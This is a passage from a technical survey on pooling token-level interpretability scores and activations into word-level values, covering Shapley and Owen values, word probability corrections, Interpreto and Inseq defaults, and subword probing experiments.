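The first row explains all the others, because any function of which tokens are present is a weighted sum of all-or-nothing terms, each of which counts only when every token in a particular set is present. If a term requires *T* tokens from *m* words, a word that supplies *k* of them gets *k*/*T* of the term when its token scores are summed and 1/*m* when it is treated as a single player. The two shares are equal when every word involved supplies the same number of tokens. Summing therefore gives the right score for effects within one word and for effects that require one token from each of several words.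 It gives the wrong score when an effect requires words that supply different numbers of tokens, such as a split word and a whole word.

Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021) prove a related result in *groupShapley*. Summed values and group values agree if the model's output is a sum of separate functions, one for each group of inputs, and the groups are statistically independent. They need independence because they handle a missing input by averaging over its likely values given the inputs that are present. If a fixed mask replaces missing tokens, the first condition is enough. Neither condition is realistic for language, because a model that reads "not good" as negative isn't adding separate contributions from the two words, and neighbouring words are far from independent.

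The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Jullum and colleagues tested what happens without them by simulating ten features in three or five groups. With linear models, stronger correlation between groups widened the gap between the two calculations, but adding products of two features from different groups didn't. This fits the rule above, since no product uses more than one feature from the same group. With a nonlinear model, they reported a large gap for pairs of features from different groups even when all features were independent, though by the algebra it should be zero there too. Sampling noise may be the cause, since they estimated each expectation from 1,000 random draws.

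### Words as players

Scores that depend on how a tokenizer cuts the text have a close parallel in finance. *Why Groups Matter* (Chen, Chen and Ye, 2024) considers a credit model whose inputs are income and two counts of late payments. A bank can record the late payments as "under three months" and "over three months", or as "total" and "over three months". Both versions contain the same information, and the model can be adjusted to give identical outputs. But for one applicant, the Shapley values of the two late-payment counts sum to about 1/2 in the first version and 2/3 in the second. If the two counts are treated as a single player, their Shapley value is the same in both versions.

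Another of their examples shows a summed score moving in the wrong direction. The function is

*f* = σ(−10 + 10*x*₁ + 10*x*₂ − 10*x*₃)

where σ squeezes its argument into the range from 0 to 1. Think of *x*₁ and *x*₂ as the pieces of a word that supports a label, and *x*₃ as a word that opposes it. All three start at 2. Raising *x*₁ to 4 strengthens the case for the label, yet the first word's summed score falls from 1.33 to 1.16 with Shapley values and from 2.00 to 1.50 with integrated gradients. The output was already close to 1, so the total had no room to rise, and the opposing word's negative score shrank instead. As a single player, the first word stays at 1.00.

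These functions were constructed to illustrate the point, but Chen and colleagues also compared the methods on a real credit dataset. For one loan applicant, all the methods ranked late payments first, card balances second and income third, although the values differed. When they replaced one late payment with a later one, the summed scores for late payments fell under Shapley values and integrated gradients, which makes no sense because the applicant's record had got worse.

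Researchers who want token scores that add up to word scores can use the Owen value. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) explains that it is calculated like the Shapley value, but only over orders in which the members of each group follow one another. In the example where the output needs all three tokens, those orders are *abc*, *bac*, *cab* and *cba*. Token *c* is last in two of the four orders, and *a* and *b* are each last in one, so the values are 1/4 for *a*, 1/4 for *b* and 1/2 for *c*. The values of the subwords *a* and *b* now add up to the 1/2 that their word gets as a single player. *Explaining Temporal Graph Predictions With Shapley Values* (2026) derives this result in general from an equivalent two-step definition, in which the groups first divide the total and each group then divides its share among its members. Summing is therefore the right way to pool Owen values.

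The same construction extends to several levels. *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026) applies it to pixels inside nested regions of an image, and tokens are nested in words and sentences in the same way.

A different approach treats one word as a single player and leaves the rest of the text as separate tokens. Jullum and colleagues trace this idea to earlier work in game theory and set it aside because it compares a group with individuals instead of with other groups. It also loses completeness, since the word scores need not add up to the total output. Suppose a text has two words of two tokens each, and the output is 1 if all four tokens are present and 0 otherwise. Each word is scored as one of three players, alongside the other word's two tokens, so it gets 1/3. The two word scores then add up to 2/3 instead of 1.

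The Shapley value takes the list of players as given, so it doesn't settle whether words should be the players. *Dimensions of Power* (2026), a guide to such methods that uses fraud detection as its example, recommends Owen values when several signals belong to one source of evidence. The subwords of "dissonances" seem to qualify, because only the tokenizer separates them. But the model does receive them separately, and 2/3 correctly measures how much of the model's output is due to those two tokens among three. It is a poor score for a reader who takes it as a comparison of two words.

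### Deleting a subword and deleting a word

When a perturbation method scores each part of the input by deleting it alone, the scores have no fixed total, and pooling them can fail more badly. Suppose the output is 1 if at least one of a word's two subwords is present. Deleting either subword alone leaves the output at 1, so both score 0, and pooling them also gives 0. But deleting the whole word lowers the output to 0, so the word scores 1.

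| How the subwords combine | Delete *a* | Delete *b* | Sum | Mean | Max | Delete the word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both are needed | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Their effects add up | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 |

Signed max equals max in every row. Each rule gives the right answer in some row, but none does in the first. No rule that uses only the token scores could, because a word whose subwords are both irrelevant also has two scores of 0, and deleting that word changes nothing. Shapley values differ between the two words because they include the orders in which one subword is added while the other is missing, but they require more runs of the model.

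The case in the first row may not be rare. If a model can recognise "hitchhiking" from "hitch" and the context, deleting "hi" alone will have little effect. Deleting a piece also leaves a string that may never have appeared in the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues raise this worry about perturbation tests in general, because the output may drop when the altered input is unusual, not because information was lost.

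### Perturbing units or pooling scores

We can therefore score a word either by perturbing the whole word or by pooling the scores of its tokens. *Approximation of group explainers with coalition structure using Monte Carlo sampling* (2023) makes a similar distinction, and calls group scores built from individual scores "trivial" because their calculation ignores the groups until the end.

For perturbation methods, the first route, treating each word as a player, is usually better and takes less computation. The exact Shapley formula for one of *n* players has 2ⁿ⁻¹ terms. For a text with 25 tokens that form 18 words, this is about 16.8 million terms with tokens as players and 131,072 with words. Jullum and colleagues see no reason to prefer summing token scores afterwards, since it takes longer and doesn't give proper Shapley values for the groups. Summing does preserve the location of an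 effect inside a word, but Owen values can also provide this.

Gradient methods use the second approach because a model has no input coordinate for a word. One backward pass returns the derivative for every coordinate of every token, and pooling these derivatives takes almost no extra compute.

With gradient times input, the two routes turn out to meet. Multiply the input vectors of all the tokens in a word by a common factor λ, and ask how fast the output *y* changes as λ moves away from 1. By the chain rule,

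d*y*/dλ = Σₜ Σⱼ *x*ₜⱼ · ∂*y*/∂*x*ₜⱼ

where *t* runs over the word's tokens. The right-hand side is the sum of their gradient-times-input scores, so the sum is exactly the sensitivity of the output to the whole word. This is a reason to prefer the sum even for a method that isn't complete. It works because the effects of very small changes always add up. Deletion is a large change, and if either subword is enough and the output is flat around the input, both gradients are zero and so is their sum.

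The argument applies only to signed scores that are multiplied by the input. Some methods report only the size of the gradient, or how much it varies under noise. Their token scores have no total that pooling should preserve, and there is no similar derivation of a pooling rule for them.

### The probability of a word

Language models assign a probability to each token given the tokens before it. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a word is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log probability must equal the sum of their log probabilities. If the three tokens of "dissonances" have probabilities of 0.01, 0.5 and 0.8, the word has a probability of 0.004. The tokens' natural log probabilities are −4.61, −0.69 and −0.22, which add up to −5.52. Their mean, −1.84, corresponds to a probability of 0.16, which is not the probability of the word or any of its tokens. Max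 would return the log probability of the most predictable token, and signed max that of the least predictable. Inseq follows the chain rule when it merges tokens, multiplying probabilities and summing cross-entropies.

Many tokenizers, including those of the GPT models, complicate this rule by attaching a space to the front of a word's first token. The token for "mark" then shows where the word begins but not where it ends, because "er" may follow to make "marker". The token's probability therefore covers every word that begins with it. *How to Compute the Probability of a Word* (Pimentel and Meister, 2024) and *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound* (Oh and Schuler, 2024) independently pointed out this problem.

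Oh and Schuler prove that word probabilities calculated this way can add up to more than 1. If a model assigns a probability of 1 to the next token being *j*₁, and a probability of 1 to *j*₂ following it within the same word, then the words *j*₁ and *j*₁*j*₂ both get a probability of 1. In their more natural example, "matron" is more plausible than "mat" after "I was a", but GPT-2 splits "matron" into "mat" and "ron". The probability of "matron" is therefore that of "mat" multiplied by a number no greater than 1, so it can never exceed the probability of "mat".

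Both papers arrive at the same correction:

*p*(word) = *p*(tokens) × *P*(new word next | context and word) / *P*(new word next | context)

where the end of the text also counts as a new word. Suppose the token "mark" has a probability of 0.02 after "She saw the", the probability that a new word comes next is 0.98 before "mark" and 0.7 after it. The corrected probability of the word is 0.02 × 0.7 / 0.98, or about 0.014. The model already computes every number this needs in a single pass. Tokenizers that mark the ends of words don't need the correction, although Pimentel and Meister list exceptions at punctuation and at the end of a text.

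The correction nearly cancels over a whole sentence, because the factor that multiplies one word's probability divides the next one's. The plain sum is therefore almost right for the sentence, but it can be wrong for individual words. If a model gives "ron" a high probability after "mat" and the next word is "in", the plain sum assigns to "in" some of the improbability that belongs to "mat".

It is less clear how much this correction matters in practice. Researchers use a word's surprisal, its negative log probability, to predict how long people take to read it. Pimentel and Meister found that the correction improved these predictions slightly but consistently across four English datasets, and didn't change the conclusions of the earlier studies they repeated. Oh and Schuler found that it made the predictions worse on two datasets, and they suspect that differences in the regression models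 explain the disagreement. They found a clearer effect in sentences that mislead the reader at first. In one of these, "turned" follows "room" without a comma, although the language models assign a high probability to one there. The correction moves the surprisal due to the missing comma from "turned" back to "room".

### Attention between words

Pooling attention weights from tokens into words takes both a sum and a mean. In each attention head, the weights from a token to the tokens it draws on add up to 1. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, wanted to know whether heads in the BERT model link words that are grammatically related, such as a verb and its object. They needed weights between words, but BERT's tokenizer had split about 8% of the words in their data. For each split word, they summed the weights going to its pieces and averaged the weights coming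 from them, so the weights from each word still added up to 1.

Take a word with the pieces *a* and *b*, followed by the whole word *c*:

| Attention from | to *a* | to *b* | to *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| *b* | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| *c* | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

After summing the first two columns, the weights to the split word are 0.5 from *a*, 0.6 from *b* and 0.4 from *c*. Averaging the rows for *a* and *b* then produces weights of 0.55 from the split word to itself and 0.45 to *c*, which add up to 1. If Clark and colleagues had summed in both directions, the split word's weights would have added up to 2. If they had averaged in both, its weights would have added up to 0.725 and those of *c* to 0.8.

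This requirement is weaker than the chain rule. Any weighted average of the two rows also adds up to 1, as does the row for *b* alone, so using a plain mean is partly a convention. Summing the columns also gives split words higher scores. A head that spreads its attention evenly over ten tokens gives 0.3 to a three-piece word and 0.1 to a whole one. Clark and colleagues took the word with the most attention as a head's prediction, so this could change their results, though with 8% of words split the effect can't be large. *An Exploratory Study on Code Attention in BERT* (2022) applied their method to Java code and reported similar results whether or not the samples contained split tokens.

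### Raw activations

Raw activations have no comparable total that the word's vector has to match, because the three rows for "dissonances" don't divide up a change in the output and aren't probabilities or shares of a fixed weight. The vector the model would have computed if its tokenizer had kept the word whole doesn't provide a target either, since that would be a different model with a different vocabulary.

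Researchers therefore often choose a pooling method by convention. *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT* (2026) represents each split word by the vector of its first subword so that every word has a single vector of 768 numbers in each layer. The sum, the mean or the last subword would also give one such vector. A choice between them has to depend on how well each serves the vector's purpose, for example how accurately a probe can predict a word's grammatical case from it.

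## What software and published studies do by default

Researchers who don't choose a pooling rule get their library's default. Defaults differ between libraries, and one library's documentation is inconsistent about its default.

### Activations

Interpreto offers six units for activations. As of March 2026 they work like this:

| Unit | Output | Special tokens |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens | One vector per token | Kept, including padding |
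| Token | One vector per token | Removed |
| Word | One pooled vector per word | Removed |
| Sentence | One pooled vector per sentence | Removed |
| Sample | One pooled vector per text | Removed |
| First token | The vector of the special token that opens the text | Only that one kept |

Padding is filler that makes all texts in a batch equally long. If a 10-token text shares a batch with a 40-token one, "all tokens" returns 40 rows for the shorter text, and a user who averages all 40 by hand mixes 30 rows of filler into the result.

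The mean is the default rule for pooling tokens into words, sentences and samples. "Token" is listed in the documentation as the default unit, but the extraction function has no default unit, so users have to choose one. The developers recommend using the first token for classification and separate tokens for other tasks. Neither recommendation requires pooling, so the mean applies only when a user chooses a unit larger than a token.

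The unit can change again when researchers name the features they have found, which Interpreto calls concepts. As of December 2025, Interpreto's *Concept Interpretations* describes two methods. The first lists the five inputs on which a concept is most active, and uses words by default. The second gives 30 examples to a language model, which writes a label, and uses tokens by default. The second method also adds no surrounding text by default, so the model might receive "son" without the rest of "dissonances". Neither method has a setting for the pooling rule.

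NeuroX, another library for extracting activations, reduces a word's subword activations to one vector by taking the first, the last or the average. It takes the last by default and doesn't offer sum, max or signed max. It removes special tokens unless the user asks for them. To find word boundaries, it splits the sentence at spaces, tokenizes each word separately to count its pieces, and then uses those counts to group the sentence's tokens into words. If the tokenizer drops a word, for instance because of an unusual character, NeuroX returns a vector of zeros for it.

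Because NeuroX splits text at spaces, the first word in its example sentence, "Hello, how are you?", is "Hello," with the comma included. The comma is the word's last token, so the default vector for the word is the activation at the comma. Researchers can avoid this by putting spaces around punctuation first, and many language datasets already have these spaces.

An older NeuroX function, now deprecated, suggests why the last subword became a common choice. For bidirectional recurrent networks, it took the forward half of the vector from the last subword and the backward half from the first, the points at which each pass had read the whole word. A left-to-right model has only the forward half, so the last subword is the natural choice. The argument is weaker for BERT, where each token's activation can depend on tokens on both sides.

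### Attribution scores

Interpreto pools attribution scores separately from activations, and only for gradient methods. The options are mean, max, min, sum and signed max. Interpreto's *Saliency* and *Integrated Gradients* pages both give the mean as the default. Other documents differ from these pages on the default unit and on whether the software multiplies gradients by the input. The code comments in Jourdan and Poché's notebook, *Interpreto attribution tutorial*, give two different default units.

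| Document | Date | Default unit | Multiplies by input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreto, integrated gradients page | September 2025 | Word | Yes |
| Interpreto, saliency page | January 2026 | Word | Yes |
| Interpreto, overview of attribution methods | January 2026 | None given | No |
| Jourdan and Poché | March 2026 | Token in one comment, all tokens in another | None given |
| Poché and colleagues, revised text | Cites work from 2026 | Word | Yes |

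The method pages are the best evidence because they list each argument's default in a format that developers usually generate from the code. The current defaults are therefore most likely word, mean and multiplication by the input. But PyPI's *Interpretability toolbox for LLMs* listed version 0.4.20 in May 2026, later than the dated pages in the table, so setting all three explicitly is safer.

The mean is a strange default for integrated gradients, because averaging the scores within words usually destroys the method's completeness.

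Inseq has two aggregators for merging tokens: the span aggregator, which merges neighbouring tokens that the user specifies, and the subword aggregator, which finds the words itself. Both use signed max by default, so in Inseq's example 0.3, −0.7 and 0.1 become −0.7. Poché and colleagues, in their comparison of libraries, mark Inseq as lacking control over granularity. This seems wrong, unless they mean something narrower than merging tokens.

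Inseq's subword aggregator looks for a mark that some tokenizers put at the start of each word. Any token without the mark is merged into the word before it, usually including commas. GPT-2-style tokenizers use a different mark, so with the default settings Inseq merges nothing and prints a warning. As of September 2025, the code also never merges the last token of a text. This works if the text ends with a special token, but otherwise a final "dissonances" stays split into "disson" and "ances".

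The scores that signed max pools often include no negative values. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of inseq*, since version 0.3.3 Inseq by default reduces each token's attribution vector to its length, the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. It then rescales the scores to add up to 1 for each generated token. A length can't be negative, so signed max and max give the same result if users merge subwords after this step. This default applies to gradient methods, including integrated gradients. Inseq's occlusion method, which replaces one token at a time and measures the change in the output, can still give negative scores.

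Occlusion scores can also differ between libraries before any pooling, because the libraries mask different units. Inseq replaces one token at a time, and its users merge the scores afterwards, while Interpreto masks whole words by default. If a word has two tokens and either one is enough for the model to make the same prediction, the word's score is zero with Inseq and large with Interpreto.

Inseq uses other rules for scores that describe the model's predictions, such as probabilities. As of May 2024, it multiplied probabilities and perplexities and summed entropies, cross-entropies and two measures of how much context changes a prediction. These rules mostly follow from the chain rule of probability, but Inseq also multiplies the differences between each token's probability and that of an alternative, which doesn't. Suppose a word and its alternative have two tokens each, with a probability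 of 0.5 for each token of the word and 0.6 for each token of the alternative. Each difference is −0.1, so their product is +0.01. The difference between the two words' probabilities is actually 0.25 − 0.36, or −0.11, so the default gets both the size and the sign wrong.

These defaults may have changed. Signed max was still the default in the code in September 2025, but Gitpedia's *Inseq* lists "New Aggregators" in the title of version 0.7.0, from February 2026, and piwheels' *inseq* dates version 0.7.1 to March 6, 2026. The default table in a 0.7 release would show whether the rules above still apply.

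### The same scores under two defaults

Suppose both libraries start from the same signed token scores for four words:

| Word | Token scores | Mean (Interpreto's default) | Signed max (Inseq's default) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dissonances | 0.6, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| angular | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| melodic | −0.7, 0.2, 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| twists | 0.3, 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

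The word that most raised the output is "angular" with Interpreto's default and "dissonances" with Inseq's. If the words are ranked by absolute size, Interpreto's top word is still "angular", but Inseq's becomes "melodic", which has the smallest sum of the four in absolute size. Neither result is an error, and the model and attribution method are the same throughout.

Published studies vary as much as software does. TopEx sums token scores into words, the attribution-graph study averages over sentences, the BERT study of argument structure takes the first subword, and SharedSAE keeps the last token of each aligned stretch. These differences don't by themselves suggest carelessness, since the studies pool different kinds of value for different purposes. But readers can't tell from a phrase like "word-level scores" which pooling method a study used.

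### Answers with several tokens

Attribution scores for generated text form a matrix, so finding which input words influenced an answer requires pooling over both the answer's tokens and the subwords of each input word. Inseq's span aggregator pools over the output first, then the input, using the same rule for both.

The order makes no difference if both steps use the sum, the mean or the max. Two rounds of signed max also give the same value in either order, unless there is a tie. The attribution-graph study averaged all the links between two sentences, so it didn't have to choose an order.

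The order matters when the two rules differ. Suppose a two-token word influences a two-token answer:

| Input token | Score for first answer token | Score for second answer token |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| *b* | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Summing over the answer first gives 0.1 for *a* and 0.4 for *b*, so the max is 0.4. Taking the max over the subwords first gives 0.5 and 0.2, which add up to 0.7. Both procedures match the description "we summed over the answer and took the maximum over subwords".

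### One word, many occurrences

Researchers often want to know which words matter to a model in general. They then pool a second time, over all the places where a word occurs in a corpus. If the word occurs *N* times with scores *s*₁ to *s*_N, the two usual averages are

mean signed score = (1/*N*) Σᵢ *s*ᵢ

mean absolute score = (1/*N*) Σᵢ |*s*ᵢ|

A word's mean signed score measures which way it pushes the output on balance, while its mean absolute score measures how much it moves the output in either direction. In a classifier of product reviews, "cheap" might score +0.6 in half of its occurrences and −0.6 in the other half, while "nice" always scores +0.3. "Nice" then ranks first by mean signed score (0.3 against 0), and "cheap" ranks first by mean absolute score (0.6 against 0.3). The signed ranking is useful for finding words that indicate a good review, and the absolute ranking is useful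 for finding words that the classifier is sensitive to.

Averaging cancels noise in signed scores but not in absolute scores. Suppose a word has no real effect, but the attribution method gives it random scores with a standard deviation of 0.1. As *N* grows, its mean signed score approaches zero, while its mean absolute score approaches 0.08. By mean absolute score, it therefore ranks above a word that reliably contributes +0.05.

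Rare words are a problem for both averages. If 1,000 words occur once each and their scores are only this random noise, the highest score will be about 0.32 on average, and a ranking by mean signed score will put that word above many words with real effects. For words that occur 100 times, the standard deviation of the average is only 0.01. A simple remedy is to require a minimum count, and Interpreto's examples for concept labelling use thresholds of 5 and 20 occurrences. Summing scores instead of averaging them favours common words, since a word with 10,000 occurrences at 0.01 each totals 100 and one with 10 occurrences at 0.5 each totals 5.

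Interpreto's list of most active inputs effectively takes the max over a word's occurrences, because one very strong occurrence is enough to put the word on the list. The list shows where a concept is strongest, but not whether the concept is active on most occurrences of the word.

The point at which a researcher takes absolute values also matters. Suppose a word of two tokens occurs twice, with token scores of 0.5 and −0.3 the first time and −0.6 and 0.2 the second time. The researcher sums over subwords and averages over occurrences:

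| Absolute values taken | First occurrence | Second occurrence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before summing the subwords | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| After summing the subwords | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| After averaging the occurrences | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.1 |

The largest result is eight times the smallest. TopEx, in its main version, takes absolute values after summing the subwords.

### What to report

Another researcher needs five pieces of information to reproduce a pooled score:

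- The unit, such as a word, sentence or whole text. Corpus results also need a definition of "the same word", because software may ignore case or group "bad" with "badly".
- The segmenter that found the units, and what it does with punctuation. One list of top words in Interpreto's documentation contains both "bad" and "bad.".
- Whether the pooled values include special tokens and padding.
- The rule for each step, in order: over the coordinates of a token's vector, over subwords, over the tokens of an answer and over occurrences in a corpus.
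- The treatment of sign, which covers whether the token scores can be negative, where absolute values come in, and whether the final ranking is by signed or absolute value.

Naming the library and its version helps readers check this list but can't replace it, because Interpreto's documents are so inconsistent with each other. A full description can be short, as in this example: "We summed gradient times input over coordinates and removed special tokens and padding. We split the text into words at spaces, with punctuation separate, and summed each word's subword scores. We ignored case, averaged the signed scores of each word with at least 20 occurrences, and ranked words by the absolute value of the average." Publishing the token scores too lets readers try another rule, which they can't do with the pooled scores alone.

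## Probing experiments on where a word's information sits

There is no correct vector for a word to check a pooled vector against, so researchers compare pooling rules on raw activations by training probes. They train a probe on the output of each rule and keep everything else the same. In most of these experiments, sum, mean and max give nearly the same accuracy. When researchers keep only one of a word's tokens instead, their choice of token affects accuracy far more.

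### Nine ways to combine a word's pieces

In 2021, Ács and colleagues compared many ways to represent a word using the activations of its subwords. Earlier studies of parsing had found that the choice made no difference, and the paper that introduced BERT had used the first subword for finding names without testing alternatives. Besides sum, mean and max, Ács and colleagues tested the first subword, the last, the last two joined end to end, and a weighted mix of the first and last. They also tested two small networks that learn how to combine the subwords. Learned attention takes a weighted sum of them, and an LSTM, a recurrent network, reads them in order.

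They applied all nine methods to layer 6 of mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa, which have 12 layers each. The tasks were morphology (14 probes for properties such as case and gender), part-of-speech tagging, and named entity recognition, which means finding and classifying the names of people, places and organisations. Each morphological probe had 2,000 training sentences and 200 test sentences. No target word appeared in both sets, so a probe couldn't succeed by memorising words. These are some of the accuracies for mBERT, in percent:

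| Probe | First | Last | Sum | Mean | Max | Learned attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish noun case | 33.0 | 90.7 | 87.4 | 88.1 | 86.2 | 93.9 |
| Czech adjective gender | 41.5 | 77.1 | 64.2 | 63.0 | 63.0 | 75.6 |
| German adjective gender | 58.9 | 77.9 | 67.7 | 71.6 | 70.0 | 76.1 |
| English verb form | 83.7 | 91.2 | 89.0 | 89.7 | 89.5 | 90.7 |
| Arabic noun case | 76.5 | 73.3 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 73.5 | 75.5 |
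| Average of all 14 | 72.0 | 87.0 | 84.5 | 84.8 | 84.3 | 87.5 |

Across the 14 probes and both models, the best and worst of sum, mean and max differ by 1.2 points on average and by 3.9 at most. The gap between using the first and last subword averages 14.3 points and reaches 57.7. Many of the smaller gaps may be due to chance, since the standard error is about 2.3 points at 88% accuracy on 200 test sentences.

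Arithmetic partly explains why the three rules agree. In a word of two tokens, the sum is twice the mean, and the max of each coordinate is the mean plus half the distance between the two values. Max therefore stays close to the mean unless the tokens differ a lot. Most words have few tokens, and mBERT's tokenizer produces only 2.32 per word on average even in Finnish.

Pooling all of a word's subwords can still lower accuracy. For Czech adjectives, sum, mean and max all score about 13 points or more below the last subword alone, presumably because the ending marks the gender and the other subwords dilute it. For Czech nouns the loss is under three points. Learned attention avoids most of this loss by learning which subword to weight most. It gave the largest weight to the last subword for 83.7% of test words in mBERT and 81.5% in XLM-RoBERTa. The exception was Arabic noun case, where the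 first subword got the largest weight for 60% of words. Ács and colleagues suggest that modern Arabic often drops its case endings, so the subword nearest to a preceding preposition may be a better guide to case.

The last subword may do well here more because of how the words are spelled than because of how the models work. Finnish and Czech mark grammar at the ends of words, and the study included no language that relies strongly on prefixes. The last subword's advantage over the first is also largest in the lower layers, where attention has mixed the subwords little. For Finnish noun case, probing the last subword in those layers is up to eight times as accurate as probing the first.

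The other two tasks depend less on pooling. In part-of-speech tagging, sum, mean and max are within 0.3 points of each other for every language and model, although in Korean the first subword does much worse than the last (84.8% against 93.6% in mBERT). In named entity recognition, the three are within 0.8 points of each other, and the first subword does better than the last in all nine languages and both models, by at most 0.7 points.

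English text shows little of the effect because the two tokenizers leave most of its words whole. The English verb-form probe shows a gap of 7.5 points between first and last, but the morphological test sets consisted almost entirely of split words, with only 4.0% left whole for mBERT. If split words have a gap of 7.5 points and make up 14.3% of a text, the overall gap is about 1 point. In English part-of-speech tagging, which covers every word, mBERT's gap was 0.2 points.

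### Grammar and meaning can sit in different pieces

A word's ending may reveal its case without revealing its meaning. Agarwal, Fincke and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Subword Pooling Strategy on Cross-lingual Event Detection*, studied a task that depends more on meaning: finding the words that report an event, such as an attack. They built detectors on a large version of XLM-RoBERTa, and mostly trained them on English and tested them on other languages. The scores below are F1, which combines the share of events found with the share of detections that are correct:

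| Training and test language | First | Last | Mean | Learned attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, Arabic | 42.0 | 53.3 | 44.3 | 58.0 |
| Arabic, Arabic | 60.5 | 63.0 | 61.1 | 62.5 |
| English, Korean | 65.4 | 40.4 | 52.9 | 63.1 |
| Korean, Korean | 74.7 | 74.5 | 77.2 | 77.1 |

The best subword to use depends on where the stem, the part with the core meaning, appears in a language's words. XLM-RoBERTa's tokenizer splits "attacked" into "attack" and "ed", so the first subword is useful. It splits the Arabic word for "and he attacked" into "w" ("and") and "hAjm" ("he attacked"), so the first subword is nearly useless. Agarwal and colleagues confirmed this using software that locates Arabic stems. Taking the first subword that overlaps the stem gave an average score of 62.6 over three Arabic datasets, compared with 49.9 for the first subword and 54.4 for the mean.

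But the gaps nearly vanish when the training and test languages match. All five rules in the study, including one that gives more weight to rare subwords, score within 2.5 points of each other in Arabic and 3.3 in Korean, so the detector can evidently learn to use whatever the rule gives it. The large gaps arise because a detector trained on English stems is given an Arabic conjunction or a Korean ending, which makes them evidence more about transfer between languages than about how much information each piece contains.

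Frequent splitting doesn't always make pooling important either. Polish event words have 2.1 pieces on average, as many as Arabic ones, but the pooling rules' scores differ by only 2.1 points. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that Polish endings depend on the stem, so that the model represents some of the word's meaning in every piece, but they didn't test this.

*LAMB* (2026), which describes a language model for Latin, cites a 2025 comparison on Latin morphology in which the mean again did worst. On texts unlike the training data, the last subword scored 80.16, the first 79.36 and the mean 77.64. In named entity recognition the last subword also did well, but the mean did best once the tokenizer followed the boundaries between stems and endings, so a better tokenizer can change which pooling rule works best.

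### Pooling over characters

Models that read single characters have many more values to pool per word, so the rules have more room to disagree. Tang, Sennrich and Nivre (2020), in *Understanding Pure Character-Based Neural Machine Translation*, probed a recurrent network that translates Finnish into English character by character. They also passed each word's activations through an LSTM with random weights that they never trained, which gives a result that depends on the order of the characters. These are accuracies in percent at layer 5:

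| Property | First | Last | Mean | Max | Random LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 91.4 | 87.4 | 94.8 | 94.2 | 92.6 |
| Singular or plural | 72.9 | 72.1 | 75.3 | 73.5 | 94.1 |
| Grammatical case | 55.5 | 56.6 | 58.2 | 58.3 | 87.5 |
| Word sense | 83.0 | 80.9 | 81.6 | 75.6 | 82.9 |

In the three grammatical rows, pooling all the characters beats taking one, so no single position holds all the information. For word sense (choosing between possible translations of an ambiguous word), the first character beats both mean and max. Max is also six points below mean on this task, a much wider gap than in most of the subword experiments.

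Although it has learned nothing about Finnish, the random LSTM raises accuracy on case from about 58% to 87.5%. Much of the grammatical information must therefore lie in the order of the activations, which mean and max discard. The random LSTM didn't help the translation model with subword tokens that Tang and colleagues tested for comparison. That comparison is weak, though, because the model's part-of-speech scores were oddly low, at around 40%, and Tang and colleagues could find no error to explain them.

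The earlier *On the Linguistic Representational Power of Neural Machine Translation Models* (Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues, 2019) found that "last" beat the mean by 1.3 to 4.4 points in predicting morphology in German, Czech and Russian. Its "last" combined both ends of the word, as the older NeuroX function does for bidirectional networks, so the result doesn't contradict the finding that pooling beats a single position. In Tang and colleagues' network, only the first layer was bidirectional.

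### How decoders assemble a word at its last piece

In Llama, Mistral and other decoder models, each token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it. The activation for "dis" in "dissonances" therefore can't reflect "son" or "ances". Of the three pieces, only "ances" has an activation that can reflect the whole word, though the model doesn't necessarily combine the pieces there.

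Kaplan and colleagues probed Llama 2-7B with 10,000 English words of two to four tokens, and with nonwords made by shuffling tokens between those words so that a typical ending still came last. A simple classifier using the last token's activation distinguished words from nonwords with up to 89% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Using the second-to-last token of longer words, it reached only 61%. The difference suggests that the model detects complete words, not just pieces that often occur together.

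They then inserted the last token's activation into a prompt that asked the model to repeat a word twice. From this single vector, the model reproduced the full word in 64% of cases at the best layers. It failed at every layer for 22.6% of the words. These failures don't prove that the words' representations are incomplete, but the last token's activation may represent a sizeable minority of words poorly.

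Busigin and Pinter traced in more detail how the model assembles a word from its pieces. They split English words that the tokenizer normally keeps whole, which gave them the whole word's activation as a reference. In Llama 2-7B, the main step occurs in layer 1, counting from zero. Attention in that layer copies a signal from the earlier piece to the last one, and the feed-forward network then combines the signal with the last piece's own activation.

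To test the role of attention, they compared pairs such as "po" + "or", which the model assembles well, and "err" + "or", which it assembles badly. They copied the output of layer 1's attention at the second piece from the good run into the bad one. Across 6,409 pairs, this moved the final representation 53% of the way towards the word in the good run. The same two stages appeared in all twelve models they tested.

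The more pieces a word has, the more layers it takes for information from all of them to reach the last one, from about layer 2 for two pieces to about layer 6 for six. The best pooling rule can therefore depend on the layer. If "dissonances" is split into "dis", "son" and "ances", the input embedding of "ances" contains nothing about the other two pieces, so keeping only the last piece discards most of the word. A few layers later, the last piece alone may hold nearly all of the word's information.

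Whether the model assembles a word from its tokens also depends on where the word is split. It assembles "advanced" from "ad" and "vanced", but not from "advance" and "d". With the second split, the model's predicted continuations include "raft", as if "d" had begun a new word. The last token's row then represents something other than "advanced", while a mean would at least include "advance". Busigin and Pinter could study only words that have a whole-word token, so their results may not extend to the rare words and names that tokenizers always split.

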